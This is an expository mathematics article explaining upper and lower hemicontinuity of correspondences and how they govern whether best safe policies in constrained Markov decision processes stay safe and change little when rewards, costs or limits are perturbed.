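# Upper and lower hemicontinuity, and when a small change in reward changes the best safe policy only a little

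## The problem: choosing the best policy from a set of safe ones

In set-valued analysis, upper and lower hemicontinuity are properties of a *correspondence*, a rule that assigns a set of points to each parameter. A correspondence is upper hemicontinuous at a parameter if, roughly, a small change in the parameter adds no points far from the original set. It is lower hemicontinuous if, after a small change, every point of the original set still has a point of the new set close to it. A correspondence with both properties is continuous.

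Mathematicians and economists mostly use upper and lower hemicontinuity to study optimisation problems in which the permitted options depend on uncertain data. One example comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from numerical rewards. The options are policies, or rules of behaviour, and the permitted policies are those that stay within stated safety limits. The people who set the rewards and limits will get some of the numbers slightly wrong or revise them later. Ideally, a small change in the reward would change the agent's behaviour only slightly and keep it safe. This happens in some cases, and hemicontinuity largely explains which.

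### Policies, returns and safety limits

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An initial distribution μ gives the probability of each starting state. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, and a deterministic policy takes one action with probability 1 in each state.

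Since the process may run for ever, the rewards need weights that shrink with time if their sum is to stay finite. The usual choice is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the expected discounted return

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

An ordinary MDP asks for the policy with the highest return. A constrained MDP adds one or more costs cᵢ(s, a), which accumulate in the same way, and a limit bᵢ on each:

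Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ bᵢ.

Data transmission is a simple example, which Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) use as motivation. More power makes each transmission more likely to succeed, so someone who cared only about delay would always send at full power. Limits on average and peak power rule that out, so the problem is to minimize delay within those limits.

A limit on cost states the safety requirement directly. The alternative is to subtract the costs from the reward, with suitable weights, but Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that nobody knows those weights in advance, because no simple relation links a weight to the cost of the resulting policy. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still run up a large cost on an unlucky run.

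### Occupancy measures

The return is an awkward function of the policy. In a task with two steps, the probability of taking a particular action at the second step is the probability of reaching the relevant state multiplied by the probability of choosing the action there, and the policy controls both factors. Products like this make the return non-linear in π. The cure is a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is

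ω_π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where P_π is probability under the policy π. In the words of *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), it is the total expected discounted time spent on the state-action pair, multiplied by 1−γ. That factor makes the entries add up to one. Another way to picture it is to imagine that after every step the process halts with probability 1−γ. Then ω_π(s, a) is the probability that the last thing to happen is action a in state s.

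In these variables the return is a plain weighted sum,

J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ r(s, a) ω_π(s, a),

and each cost has the same form. It remains to say which lists of numbers ω are the occupancy measures of some policy. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition by splitting off the first time step. For every state s,

Σₐ ω(s, a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) ω(s′, a′),

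where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′) and P gives the transition probabilities. The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side says where that share comes from: the process either starts in s or arrives there from another pair. Conversely, any non-negative ω that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, and dividing recovers it: π(a|s) = ω(s, a) / Σₐ′ ω(s, a′).

Finitely many linear equations, together with the requirement that no entry be negative, define the set of occupancy measures. No entry can exceed one either, so the set is a polytope, the generalisation of a polygon or polyhedron to any number of dimensions. The equations depend on the initial distribution, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, but not on the reward. Changing the reward therefore leaves the polytope the same and changes only the linear function maximised over it.

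The corners of this polytope are the deterministic policies, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. A safety limit adds one more linear inequality, Σ cᵢ(s, a) ω(s, a) ≤ (1−γ) bᵢ, which cuts off part of the polytope. What is left is again a polytope; *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for tasks of fixed length, and the same reasoning covers the discounted case. But the cut can create new corners partway along the old edges, and these belong to policies that randomise. An MDP with constraints may therefore have no optimal policy that is deterministic, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) states. If there are k limits and some policy meets them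 all, then some best safe occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of at most k + 1 deterministic policies.

If the agent never reaches a state, the division above is zero by zero, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the policy there can be anything. Many policies can therefore share one occupancy measure, differing only in what they would do in states the agent never reaches. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of an MDP.

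### What changes, and how to measure the change

The parameter θ represents whatever we perturb, which may be the reward, a safety cost, a safety limit, or several of these. Four objects depend on θ.

- The safe set F(θ) contains every policy π with Cᵢ(π, θ) ≤ bᵢ(θ) for all i. The map θ ↦ F(θ) is the feasible-policy correspondence.
- The objective J(π, θ) is the expected return of π when the parameter is θ.
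- The best safe value V(θ) is the maximum of J(π, θ) over all π in F(θ).
- The safe optimal set S(θ) contains every π in F(θ) with J(π, θ) = V(θ).

If θ affects only the reward, the safe set F(θ) is the same for every θ. If θ also affects the costs or the limits, F(θ) can change with θ.

The definition of V assumes that some policy attains the maximum. In a finite MDP, one does whenever a safe policy exists, because the polytope is compact (closed and bounded) and the objective is continuous on it. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this argument. If no policy is safe, the usual convention is V(θ) = −∞. Paternain and colleagues adopt it when they study how the best value changes with the limits, the special case where θ consists only of the limits. S(θ) may contain more than one policy, which is why Rockafellar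 and Wets (1997) define the solution of a maximisation problem as a set. Their book, *Variational Analysis*, is a standard reference on optimisation under perturbation.

"Small" needs a yardstick, and rewards and policies need different ones. For two rewards r and r′ the distance is the largest difference over all state-action pairs,

‖r − r′‖ = max |r(s, a) − r′(s, a)|.

If the reward changes from r to r′, the return of any fixed policy changes by at most ‖r − r′‖/(1−γ), since the return is an average of rewards divided by 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the reward can change the return by 1.

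For two policies the distance is total variation, taken at the state where it is largest:

d(π, π′) = maxₛ ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|.

The distance d(π, π′) runs from 0, for identical policies, to 1, for policies that share no action in at least one state. Policies that are close in this sense also have close occupancy measures. Paternain and colleagues prove that the total variation between the two occupancy measures is at most d(π, π′)/(1−γ), so small differences in behaviour do not accumulate without bound over an infinite run. However, policies with the same occupancy measure need not be close, since two policies that disagree completely in a state neither ever reaches are at distance 1 but can have the same occupancy measure.

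Suppose we compute a best safe policy at θ, but the correct parameter is a nearby θ′. This raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

1. Does the best safe value move little? That is, is V(θ′) close to V(θ)?
2. Does the chosen policy move little? An optimiser returns one member of S(θ) and, run again on the new data, one member of S(θ′). Are these two policies close?
3. Does the chosen policy remain safe? That is, does the policy picked from S(θ) still belong to F(θ′)?

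If roadworks add a second to one of a driver's two equally fast routes to work, the driver loses almost nothing but may switch to a route that shares no street with the old one. The best policy can therefore change completely while the best value hardly changes. Safety is separate from both, because a policy that uses its whole cost allowance becomes unsafe if the limit drops at all, even if the new best policy and value are almost the same as before. The literature on constrained MDPs has long treated value and behaviour as two things to check. For example, Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, look for conditions under which the optimal value and the optimal control are stable when costs, transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

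### A three-action example

The smallest example with all of these ingredients has one decision and three actions.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |

The expected cost may be at most 0.2. The agent decides once, so there is no discounting and no later state, and the occupancy measure is simply the list of probabilities that the policy gives to the three actions. Write these as p(wait), p(A) and p(B). They add up to one, so the policies form a triangle with the three deterministic policies at its corners. The safety limit reads

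p(A) + 2 p(B) ≤ 0.2.

Always taking A has an expected cost of five times the limit, and always taking B has ten times. Taking A with probability 1/5 and otherwise waiting has an expected cost of exactly 0.2, the limit, and so does taking B with probability 1/10 and otherwise waiting. The limit therefore rules out most of the triangle. The remaining policies form a smaller triangle whose corners are always waiting and these two randomised policies.

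All three kinds of perturbation are possible in this example. Raising the reward of A from 1 to 1.01 does not change the small triangle. Raising the cost of A to 1.01 moves one of its corners. Lowering the limit to 0.19 shrinks the triangle, so the policy that takes A one time in five is no longer safe. That policy is at distance 0.2 from always waiting.

### Where the terms come from

Limits of sets were studied before any of these applications. Paul Painlevé introduced them in lectures in 1902, and textbooks by Felix Hausdorff and Kazimierz Kuratowski made them widely known. A sequence of sets A₁, A₂, … has a lower limit and an upper limit. The lower limit contains the points that one can approach by picking a point from every Aₙ. The upper limit contains the points that one can approach by picking a point from each of infinitely many Aₙ, even if some are skipped. If the sets alternate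 between {0} and {1}, the lower limit is empty and the upper limit is {0, 1}. The sequence converges when the two limits are equal, which *Note on Epiconvergence* calls Kuratowski–Painlevé convergence. Lower and upper hemicontinuity apply these two ideas to sets that vary with a parameter.

*Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem* (Wilkins, 2018) reports that Kuratowski and Georges Bouligand independently introduced the two kinds of continuity for correspondences in 1932. Claude Berge, who had written his thesis on game theory, treated them systematically in *Espaces topologiques: fonctions multivoques* (1959; English translation 1963). In the preface, he complained that most textbooks ignored problems from statistics, linear programming, cybernetics and economics. The book contains the maximum theorem, which gives conditions under which the best value varies continuously and the set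 of best choices is upper hemicontinuous.

In the same year, the economist Gérard Debreu published *Theory of Value*, which gives an interpretation that closely matches the safe-policy problem. An agent's environment restricts the agent to a subset of the available actions, and Debreu asked how the best gain and the set of best actions vary with the environment. He stated the answer without a full proof and advised readers not to try to prove the part about the gain.

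Berge and Debreu both used the word "semicontinuous", as many authors still do, but not with quite the same meaning. Berge's definition of an upper semicontinuous correspondence requires compact values. Debreu's requires that limits of permitted points be permitted, a condition now known as a closed graph. His definition agrees with Berge's only because his agents choose from a compact set. Wilkins quotes a later textbook's report that economists were using five slightly different definitions.

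The older term, "semicontinuity", also has a different meaning for real-valued functions. A function is upper semicontinuous if its values near a point never rise much above its value at the point. Such a function can jump. For example, a step function is upper semicontinuous if it takes the higher value at the jump. If we treat the same function as a correspondence that assigns a one-point set to each input, upper and lower hemicontinuity are each equivalent to ordinary continuity, so the step function has neither. The prefix "hemi" makes clear that the property of correspondences is meant.

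## Upper hemicontinuity and compact values: limits of safe policies are safe

Safety limits often rest on estimates, such as the load a crane can carry or the chance that an action causes damage. As the estimates approach the truth, the policies that are safe under them should approach truly safe policies. Upper hemicontinuity guarantees this when the safe sets are compact. Authors define the property through open sets, sequences or the graph of the correspondence, and these definitions agree if the safe sets are closed and the space of policies is compact.

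### The open-set definition

Let Π be the space of all policies. A subset U of Π is open if, for every policy in U, all sufficiently close policies are also in U. The feasible-policy correspondence F is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀ if, for every open set U with F(θ₀) ⊆ U, there is an η > 0 such that

F(θ) ⊆ U whenever |θ − θ₀| < η.

F is upper hemicontinuous if, for every parameter θ₀, every open set that contains the safe set F(θ₀) also contains F(θ) for all θ close enough to θ₀.

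Ciccarone (2023), in *Lecture Notes*, illustrates the definition with two correspondences that differ only at zero:

F₁(θ) = {0} for θ ≤ 0, and [−1, 1] for θ > 0

F₂(θ) = {0} for θ < 0, and [−1, 1] for θ ≥ 0

F₁ is not upper hemicontinuous at 0, because the open interval (−½, ½) contains F₁(0) = {0} but does not contain F₁(θ) for any positive θ. F₂ is upper hemicontinuous at 0, because any open set that contains [−1, 1] also contains {0}. Upper hemicontinuity at such a jump therefore requires the value at the jump point to be the larger set. It still allows F₂ to lose almost all of its points as soon as θ drops below 0, which lower hemicontinuity would rule out.

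A correspondence that assigns the same set to every parameter is upper hemicontinuous (Oyama 2025, *Correspondences*). If only the reward changes, the safe set stays the same, so the safe-set correspondence is upper hemicontinuous.

Dorobantu, Azizzadenesheli and Yue (2022), in *Compactly Restrictable Metric Policy Optimization Problems*, use an equivalent definition, which requires that for every closed set B, the parameters at which F(θ) shares at least one point with B form a closed set. When B is the whole space Π, this means that the parameters at which some safe policy exists form a closed set, a result Wilkins (2024) proves directly in *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity*. So if no policy is safe at the true parameter, none is safe under any sufficiently accurate estimate. But even if a safe policy exists at the true parameter, there may be none under estimates arbitrarily close to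 it. In the three-action example, where waiting has zero cost and the other actions have positive cost, waiting is the only safe policy when the limit is exactly 0, and no policy is safe when the limit is below 0.

If F(θ₀) is non-empty and compact, upper hemicontinuity at θ₀ is equivalent to requiring that, for every ε > 0, every policy in F(θ) lie within ε of F(θ₀) once θ is close enough to θ₀. This is because a compact set inside an open set U keeps a positive distance from everything outside U. Without compactness, the distance condition is weaker. In Ciccarone's example, F(θ) is the open interval (θ, θ + 1), and every point of F(θ) lies within |θ − θ₀| of F(θ₀), so the distance condition holds at every θ₀. But F is not upper hemicontinuous at any θ₀, because F(θ₀) is itself an open set and contains no other F(θ).

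### Sequences and closed graphs

The sequential definition is often easier to use. F is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀ and F(θ₀) is compact if and only if, whenever θₙ → θ₀ and πₙ ∈ F(θₙ) for every n, some subsequence of the πₙ converges to a policy in F(θ₀).

To see why, suppose first that F is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀ and F(θ₀) is compact. Then F(θ₀) is nonempty, since otherwise F(θₙ) would be empty for large n. For each n, let ρₙ be a policy in F(θ₀) nearest to πₙ. The distance between πₙ and ρₙ tends to zero by upper hemicontinuity. Since F(θ₀) is compact, some subsequence of the ρₙ converges to a policy in F(θ₀), and the corresponding πₙ converge to the same policy.

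Conversely, suppose the sequential condition holds. Setting θₙ = θ₀ for every n shows that F(θ₀) is compact. If F were not upper hemicontinuous at θ₀, there would be an open set U containing F(θ₀), parameters θₙ → θ₀, and policies πₙ ∈ F(θₙ), with every πₙ outside U. Because U is open, no subsequence of these policies could converge to a point of F(θ₀), which contradicts the condition.

The closed-graph property looks similar. The graph of F is the set of all pairs (θ, π) with π ∈ F(θ), and it is closed if

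θₙ → θ₀, πₙ ∈ F(θₙ) and πₙ → π together imply π ∈ F(θ₀).

The definition of a closed graph assumes that the policies converge. In the sequential definition of upper hemicontinuity, the convergence of a subsequence is part of the conclusion. A closed graph therefore does not restrict a sequence of policies that has no convergent subsequence.

Unlike Berge, Border (1985), in *Continuity of correspondences*, leaves compact values out of the definition of upper hemicontinuity. He regards compactness as a quite distinct property, though he adds that the choice often makes no difference in applications. Separating the two helps in safety problems, because a safety rule can fail to give compact sets for reasons unrelated to the parameter.

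### When the definitions agree

**Theorem.** Suppose Π is compact. Then F has a closed graph if and only if F is upper hemicontinuous and every F(θ) is closed.

*A closed graph implies upper hemicontinuity when Π is compact.* Setting θₙ = θ₀ for every n shows that F(θ₀) contains the limits of its own convergent sequences, so it is closed. Now suppose that F is not upper hemicontinuous at θ₀. Then some open set U contains F(θ₀), and there are θₙ → θ₀ and πₙ ∈ F(θₙ) with every πₙ outside U. Since Π is compact, a subsequence of the πₙ converges to some policy π, which lies outside U because the complement of U is closed. But since the graph of F is closed, π is also in F(θ₀) and therefore in U, a contradiction.

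To show that upper hemicontinuity implies a closed graph, let θₙ → θ₀, πₙ ∈ F(θₙ) and πₙ → π, and suppose that π is not in F(θ₀). Since F(θ₀) is closed, there is an ε > 0 such that the open set of policies more than ε away from π contains F(θ₀). By upper hemicontinuity, this set also contains F(θₙ) for all large n. So πₙ is more than ε away from π for all large n, which contradicts πₙ → π.

Only the first half of the proof uses the compactness of Π, and it only needs all the sets F(θ), for θ near θ₀, to lie in one compact set. *On-line Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2019) states the equivalence in this form, for locally bounded correspondences. Boundedness alone is not enough if the space leaves out some limit points. Ciccarone takes the range [0, 1) and sets F(θ) = {e^θ} for θ < 0 and F(θ) = {0} for θ ≥ 0. As θ rises to 0, the point e^θ approaches 1, which is not in the range. The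 graph is closed because these points have no limit in the range, but F is not upper hemicontinuous at 0. The same problem can occur with a class of policies that give every action positive probability, since a sequence of them can approach a deterministic policy outside the class.

Game theorists use the compact form of the theorem. In a constrained Markov game, each player has cost limits, and the parameter is the other players' policies, which affect whether the player meets those limits. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) and *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) both show that a player's permitted set is upper hemicontinuous by noting that it lies in a compact metric space and checking that the graph is closed.

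### Two examples that separate the definitions

Each assumption of the theorem is necessary. First let the range be the whole real line, which is not compact, and set

F(θ) = {0, 1/θ} for θ ≠ 0, with F(0) = {0}.

The graph consists of the horizontal axis and the hyperbola θπ = 1. Both are closed, so the graph is closed. But F is not upper hemicontinuous at 0, because the open interval (−1, 1) contains F(0), while the point 1/θ in F(θ) lies outside it whenever 0 < |θ| < 1. As θ approaches 0, |1/θ| grows without bound, so these points have no limit that the closed graph would have to include.

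Suppose π is the force that a controller applies, and the motor cannot exert a force larger than M in either direction. The range is then [−M, M], which is compact, and the point 1/θ is no longer available when 0 < |θ| < 1/M. The permitted set is therefore {0} for θ near zero, and upper hemicontinuity holds.

For the second example, let F(θ) = (0, 1) for every θ. F is upper hemicontinuous because it is constant. Its graph is not closed, since the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … all belong to (0, 1) but their limit 0 does not. Restricting the range to the compact interval [0, 1] would not make the graph closed, because the values of F are not closed.

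| F(θ) | Upper hemicontinuous | Closed graph |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1/θ}, with F(0) = {0} | not at 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (θ, θ + 1) | nowhere | no |
| [θ, θ + 1] | yes | yes |

### What compact values add

If the set of safe policies is compact and nonempty and the objective is continuous, a best safe policy exists, even outside finite MDPs. Some sequence of safe policies has objective values that approach the best safe value V(θ), which is the supremum over safe policies. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a safe policy, and by continuity that policy attains V(θ). Without compactness, V(θ) may not be attained by any safe policy, and the safe optimal set S(θ) is then empty.

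Compact values also help when the parameter is uncertain. Suppose we know only that θ lies in some compact set K. If F is upper hemicontinuous and compact-valued, the policies that are safe for at least one θ in K form a compact set, as Oyama and Wilkins both prove. The policies that are safe for every θ in K also form a compact set, because it is an intersection of compact sets. So if at least one policy is safe for every θ in K, any continuous objective has a best policy among those that are.

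Dorobantu and colleagues show what can go wrong in continuous control, where the parameter is the current state and the correspondence assigns to each state the actions the agent may take there. In one of their examples, the state s and the action a can be any real numbers. The next state is s + tanh(a), where tanh maps a into the interval from −1 to 1, and the reward is −s² − tanh(a)². The action set is the same in every state, so the correspondence is upper hemicontinuous, but the set is not compact, and the reward has no lower bound. They then limit a to [−1, 1] and replace −s² with exp(−s²). The changed example meets the conditions of their existence theorem, which requires compact and upper hemicontinuous action sets, continuous transitions, and a bounded, upper semicontinuous reward. Under these conditions an optimal policy exists, and value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate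 of each state's value, converges to the optimal values. Every finite MDP meets these conditions.

For physical systems, Dorobantu and colleagues recommend restricting the state as well. They look for a compact region in which some continuous policy can keep the system forever, and allow only policies that keep it there. This restriction is itself a safety constraint, and it also makes the optimisation well posed. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) lets the permitted choices depend on the entire history. He too needs the permitted sets to meet continuity and compactness conditions so that the optimal values satisfy a Bellman recursion, which links the best value at one step to the best value at the next.

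### Why most safety limits satisfy the condition

For limits of the form "cost at most b", upper hemicontinuity takes little to establish. Let Π be compact, let the limit b(θ) be continuous, and let

F(θ) = { π ∈ Π : C(π, θ) ≤ b(θ) }.

It is enough that the cost C is lower semicontinuous in policy and parameter together, which means that its values near a point never fall much below its value at the point. Suppose θₙ → θ, πₙ → π and πₙ ∈ F(θₙ). Then

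C(π, θ) ≤ lim inf C(πₙ, θₙ) ≤ lim b(θₙ) = b(θ),

where lim inf is the smallest value that the costs keep returning to in the long run. So π is in F(θ), the graph is closed, and the theorem makes F upper hemicontinuous with compact values. Oyama proves the closed-graph part with the signs reversed.

A finite constrained MDP satisfies these conditions. A policy is a list of probability distributions, one for each state, and such lists form a compact set. The cost is continuous as well. For cost functions c and c′ at the parameters θ and θ′, the earlier bounds on returns and occupancy measures give

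|C(π, θ) − C(π′, θ′)| ≤ ‖c − c′‖/(1−γ) + 2‖c‖ d(π, π′)/(1−γ)².

The feasible-policy correspondence of a finite constrained MDP is therefore upper hemicontinuous wherever the costs and limits vary continuously with θ, even if no strictly safe policy exists.

Some natural safety costs are lower semicontinuous but not continuous. Suppose an agent presses a dangerous button with probability p at every step. The probability that it ever presses the button is 0 if p = 0 and 1 if p > 0. This function jumps at p = 0, but it takes the lower value there, so it is lower semicontinuous. In general, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is the supremum, over all horizons, of the probability of reaching it within that horizon. In a finite MDP, each finite-horizon probability is continuous in the policy, and a supremum of continuous functions is lower semicontinuous. An upper bound on the probability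 of ever reaching a bad state therefore gives a closed graph.

When a policy must meet several safety limits, each limit can be checked separately. Oyama and Wilkins prove that if one correspondence has a closed graph and another is upper hemicontinuous with compact values, then their intersection is upper hemicontinuous with compact values. The intersection of two lower hemicontinuous correspondences need not be lower hemicontinuous.

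The argument extends to costs that are not simple expectations. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies costs that weigh bad outcomes more heavily than an average would. It shows that the space of policies is compact and that the costs are continuous on it. Since the limits on cost are non-strict inequalities, the feasible set is closed and therefore compact. The paper then approximates this set from outside and inside, using sets indexed by a horizon T. The outer sets shrink as T grows, and their intersection is the feasible set. An outer set may contain unsafe policies at every finite T, but a policy that belongs to all the outer sets is safe. The inner sets grow with T and stay inside the feasible set, so every policy in them is safe, but they may be too small to contain a good one.

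### Strict limits

Consider a crane that can lift between 0 and 10 tonnes, and a rule that the load must be strictly below θ:

F(θ) = { x ∈ [0, 10] : x < θ }.

The operator wants to lift as much as possible. When θ = 5 there is no best load, because any load below 5 can be increased slightly and still be below 5. The loads 4.9, 4.99, 4.999, … all satisfy the rule, but they converge to 5, which violates the rule. F is also not upper hemicontinuous at 5, because the set [0, 5) is open in [0, 10] and contains F(5) but does not contain F(θ) for any θ above 5.

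Changing "below θ" to "at most θ" solves the mathematical problem. The permitted loads become [0, θ], which is compact, and the best load is θ. Whether this is also the right engineering choice depends on what happens at exactly θ. If the cable snaps there, the new rule makes snapping the cable the optimal policy. The alternative is to require a load of at most θ − δ for some fixed margin δ > 0. The permitted loads are then [0, θ − δ], which is also compact and excludes θ, but reduces capacity by δ tonnes.

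### Limits on the probability of an accident

A designer may want to limit the probability of an accident to at most α, rather than limit an expected cost. In optimisation this is called a chance constraint. Let ξ stand for everything random, and let g(π, ξ) measure how far the system goes past a safe boundary, with negative values if it stays inside, zero if it only touches the boundary, and positive values if it crosses. Whether this constraint gives a closed safe set depends on whether touching the boundary counts as an accident.

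Suppose first that it does not, so that an accident means g > 0. Let πₙ → π, and let g be continuous in the policy. If some outcome ξ causes an accident under π, then g(π, ξ) > 0, and so g(πₙ, ξ) > 0 for all large n. Every outcome that is an accident under π is thus eventually an accident under πₙ. It follows, by Fatou's lemma, that

P(accident under π) ≤ lim inf P(accident under πₙ) ≤ α.

The accident probability is lower semicontinuous, so the limit policy is safe. It is enough that g is lower semicontinuous in the policy, since g(π, ξ) > 0 then implies g(πₙ, ξ) > 0 for all large n. *Optimal control under uncertainty with joint chance state constraints* (2024) proves a version for systems governed by partial differential equations, where the decision can be a function. There, the probability that the state stays inside a closed set is upper semicontinuous, so the probability of leaving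 the set is lower semicontinuous. The same argument works when g or α depends on a parameter θ, as long as g is jointly continuous in the policy and θ, and α is continuous in θ.

If touching the boundary does count as an accident, the argument fails, because an outcome with g(π, ξ) = 0 may be harmless under every πₙ. For example, let g = xZ, where x is the decision and Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose a very narrow vehicle drives at position x, measured to the right from the centre line of a road, and an obstacle fills either the right or the left half of the road, up to the centre line. Away from the line, the vehicle hits the obstacle with probability ½. On the line, it is certain to graze the obstacle. If grazing counts as an accident and α = 0.6, every position is safe except x = 0, so the safe positions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converge to a position where an accident is certain.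 If grazing does not count, the accident probability at x = 0 is zero and every position is safe.

The two conventions differ by P(g = 0), the probability of touching the boundary exactly. If this is zero at a policy, as it often is when ξ has a continuous distribution, the accident probability is continuous there and the choice of convention does not matter. This is less reliable in computations, which usually replace the distribution with a finite sample. The experiments in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (2020), a paper on algorithms for chance constraints, use between 400 and 1,000 equally likely scenarios and allow 5 or 10 per cent of them to fail. With 400 scenarios and a 5 per cent allowance, 20 may fail, so a single scenario exactly on the boundary can decide whether a policy is feasible. Optimisers also tend to select policies at or near the limits of the constraints, where such cases occur.

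If the boundary has to count as an accident, counting near misses as partial accidents can still give a closed set. *Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Approaches for Affine Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2022) replaces the jump from "no accident" to "accident" with a ramp of width w. The simplest ramp is 0 up to g = −w, then rises in a straight line to 1 at g = 0. The average score is never less than the accident probability, so any policy that keeps this average within the limit is safe. In the road example with w = 10 centimetres, a position |x| centimetres from the line, with |x| ≤ 10, has an average score of ½ + ½(1 − |x|/10). This is at most 0.6 if the vehicle keeps at least 8 centimetres from the line. The permitted positions now form a closed set that excludes the dangerous point.

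### From estimated limits to true ones

Suppose estimates θₙ converge to the true parameter θ, and for each n we compute a policy πₙ that is safe under θₙ. If F is upper hemicontinuous with compact values, the limit of any convergent subsequence of the πₙ is safe under θ, and the distance from πₙ to the nearest policy that is safe under θ tends to zero. Both results hold for any choice of πₙ from F(θₙ), regardless of the reward or the algorithm used.

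However, this result is about limits, and it gives no margin while the estimate still has some error. Suppose the true cost limit in the three-action example is 0.2, and the estimates of it are 0.21, 0.201, 0.2001 and so on. For each estimate, the policy that takes action A with probability equal to that estimate is safe under the estimated cost limit but exceeds the true one. These policies converge to the policy that takes A with probability exactly 0.2, which is safe under the true cost limit, but no finite amount of data produces that policy.

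In a finite MDP one can at least bound the excess cost. If πₙ is safe under an estimated cost cₙ and limit bₙ, then

C(πₙ, θ) ≤ b + |bₙ − b| + ‖cₙ − c‖/(1−γ).

The last term is the earlier bound on how much a return can change, applied to the cost. The inequality does not depend on upper hemicontinuity, and using it requires a known bound on the estimation error.

A policy can exceed the safety limit by a small amount and still be much farther than that from the nearest safe policy. Suppose a task has two steps, and an accident happens only if the agent takes a risky action at both. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, the accident probability is p₁p₂. Let the true limit on this probability be 0 and the estimated limit 0.0001. The policy with p₁ = p₂ = 0.01 is safe under the estimate, but its distance from the nearest truly safe policy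 is 0.01, a hundred times the error in the limit. If an accident takes four risky actions in a row, the distance can be 0.1. Upper hemicontinuity holds in both tasks, but the error in the limit must be far smaller in the second to keep the policy equally close to a safe one.

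## Lower hemicontinuity: safe policies do not suddenly vanish

If an engineer slightly tightens one of a robot's safety limits, a policy that met every limit before may now be unsafe. Lower hemicontinuity guarantees that a small adjustment to the policy can make it safe again. Upper hemicontinuity does not guarantee this, because it allows almost the whole safe set to disappear after an arbitrarily small change.

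### Two equivalent definitions

The correspondence F is lower hemicontinuous at θ₀ if, for every open set U that contains at least one policy in F(θ₀), there is an η > 0 such that

F(θ) ∩ U ≠ ∅ whenever |θ − θ₀| < η.

If U is a small ball around a policy π that is safe at θ₀, the definition requires that for each parameter close enough to θ₀, some policy in the ball is safe, though it need not be π.

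The sequential definition requires that, whenever θₙ → θ₀ and π ∈ F(θ₀), there are policies πₙ ∈ F(θₙ) for all large n with πₙ → π. Equivalently, F(θ₀) must lie inside the Painlevé lower limit of the sets F(θₙ).

The two definitions are equivalent, as Oyama states. To prove this, suppose first that the open-set definition holds, and let θₙ → θ₀ and π ∈ F(θ₀). For each k, F(θₙ) contains a policy within 1/k of π whenever n is larger than some Nₖ, and we can choose the Nₖ to increase with k. For Nₖ < n ≤ Nₖ₊₁, let πₙ be a policy in F(θₙ) within 1/k of π. Then πₙ → π. Conversely, if the open-set definition fails for some U, there are parameters θₙ → θ₀ for which F(θₙ) contains no policy in U. A policy in both F(θ₀) and U then cannot be the limit of policies πₙ ∈ F(θₙ), since these would eventually have to enter U.

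Oyama distinguishes the two kinds of hemicontinuity by how a set can jump as θ moves away from θ₀. An upper hemicontinuous set may suddenly shrink but not grow, and a lower hemicontinuous set may suddenly grow but not shrink. Ciccarone's F₁, which is {0} up to θ = 0 and [−1, 1] afterwards, is therefore lower hemicontinuous at 0. His F₂ already equals [−1, 1] at θ = 0. It is not lower hemicontinuous there, because the interval (½, 1) contains points of F₂(0) but no point of F₂(θ) for negative θ.

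If U is the whole policy space, the definition implies that when a safe policy exists at θ₀, one also exists at every nearby parameter. The parameters that allow a safe policy therefore form an open set, whereas upper hemicontinuity makes them a closed set.

Lower hemicontinuity does not depend on whether the safe sets include their boundaries, because an open set that meets the closure of a set also meets the set itself. The crane rule "load strictly below θ" is lower hemicontinuous but not upper hemicontinuous. When the safe sets are also closed and convex, lower hemicontinuity guarantees a continuous selection by Michael's selection theorem.

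### How a safe set can collapse

Let a factory run a process at any level x between 0 and 1. At full level the process emits θ units of a toxic gas, or absorbs the gas if θ is negative, and the rule is that net emissions must not exceed zero:

F(θ) = { x ∈ [0, 1] : θx ≤ 0 }.

If θ ≤ 0, every level is allowed. If θ > 0, however small, only x = 0 is allowed. F has a closed graph and is upper hemicontinuous, but it is not lower hemicontinuous at 0, because F(0) contains every level above ½ and F(θ) contains none of them for θ > 0. If the factory's profit is x, the best safe value falls from 1 to 0 when θ becomes positive.

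The emissions θx change by at most |θ|, so they vary continuously. The set of safe levels changes suddenly because the limit is zero. With a limit of 0.01, the factory could run at any level up to full until θ reached 0.01, and at any level up to 0.01/θ beyond that, so the set of safe levels would vary continuously.

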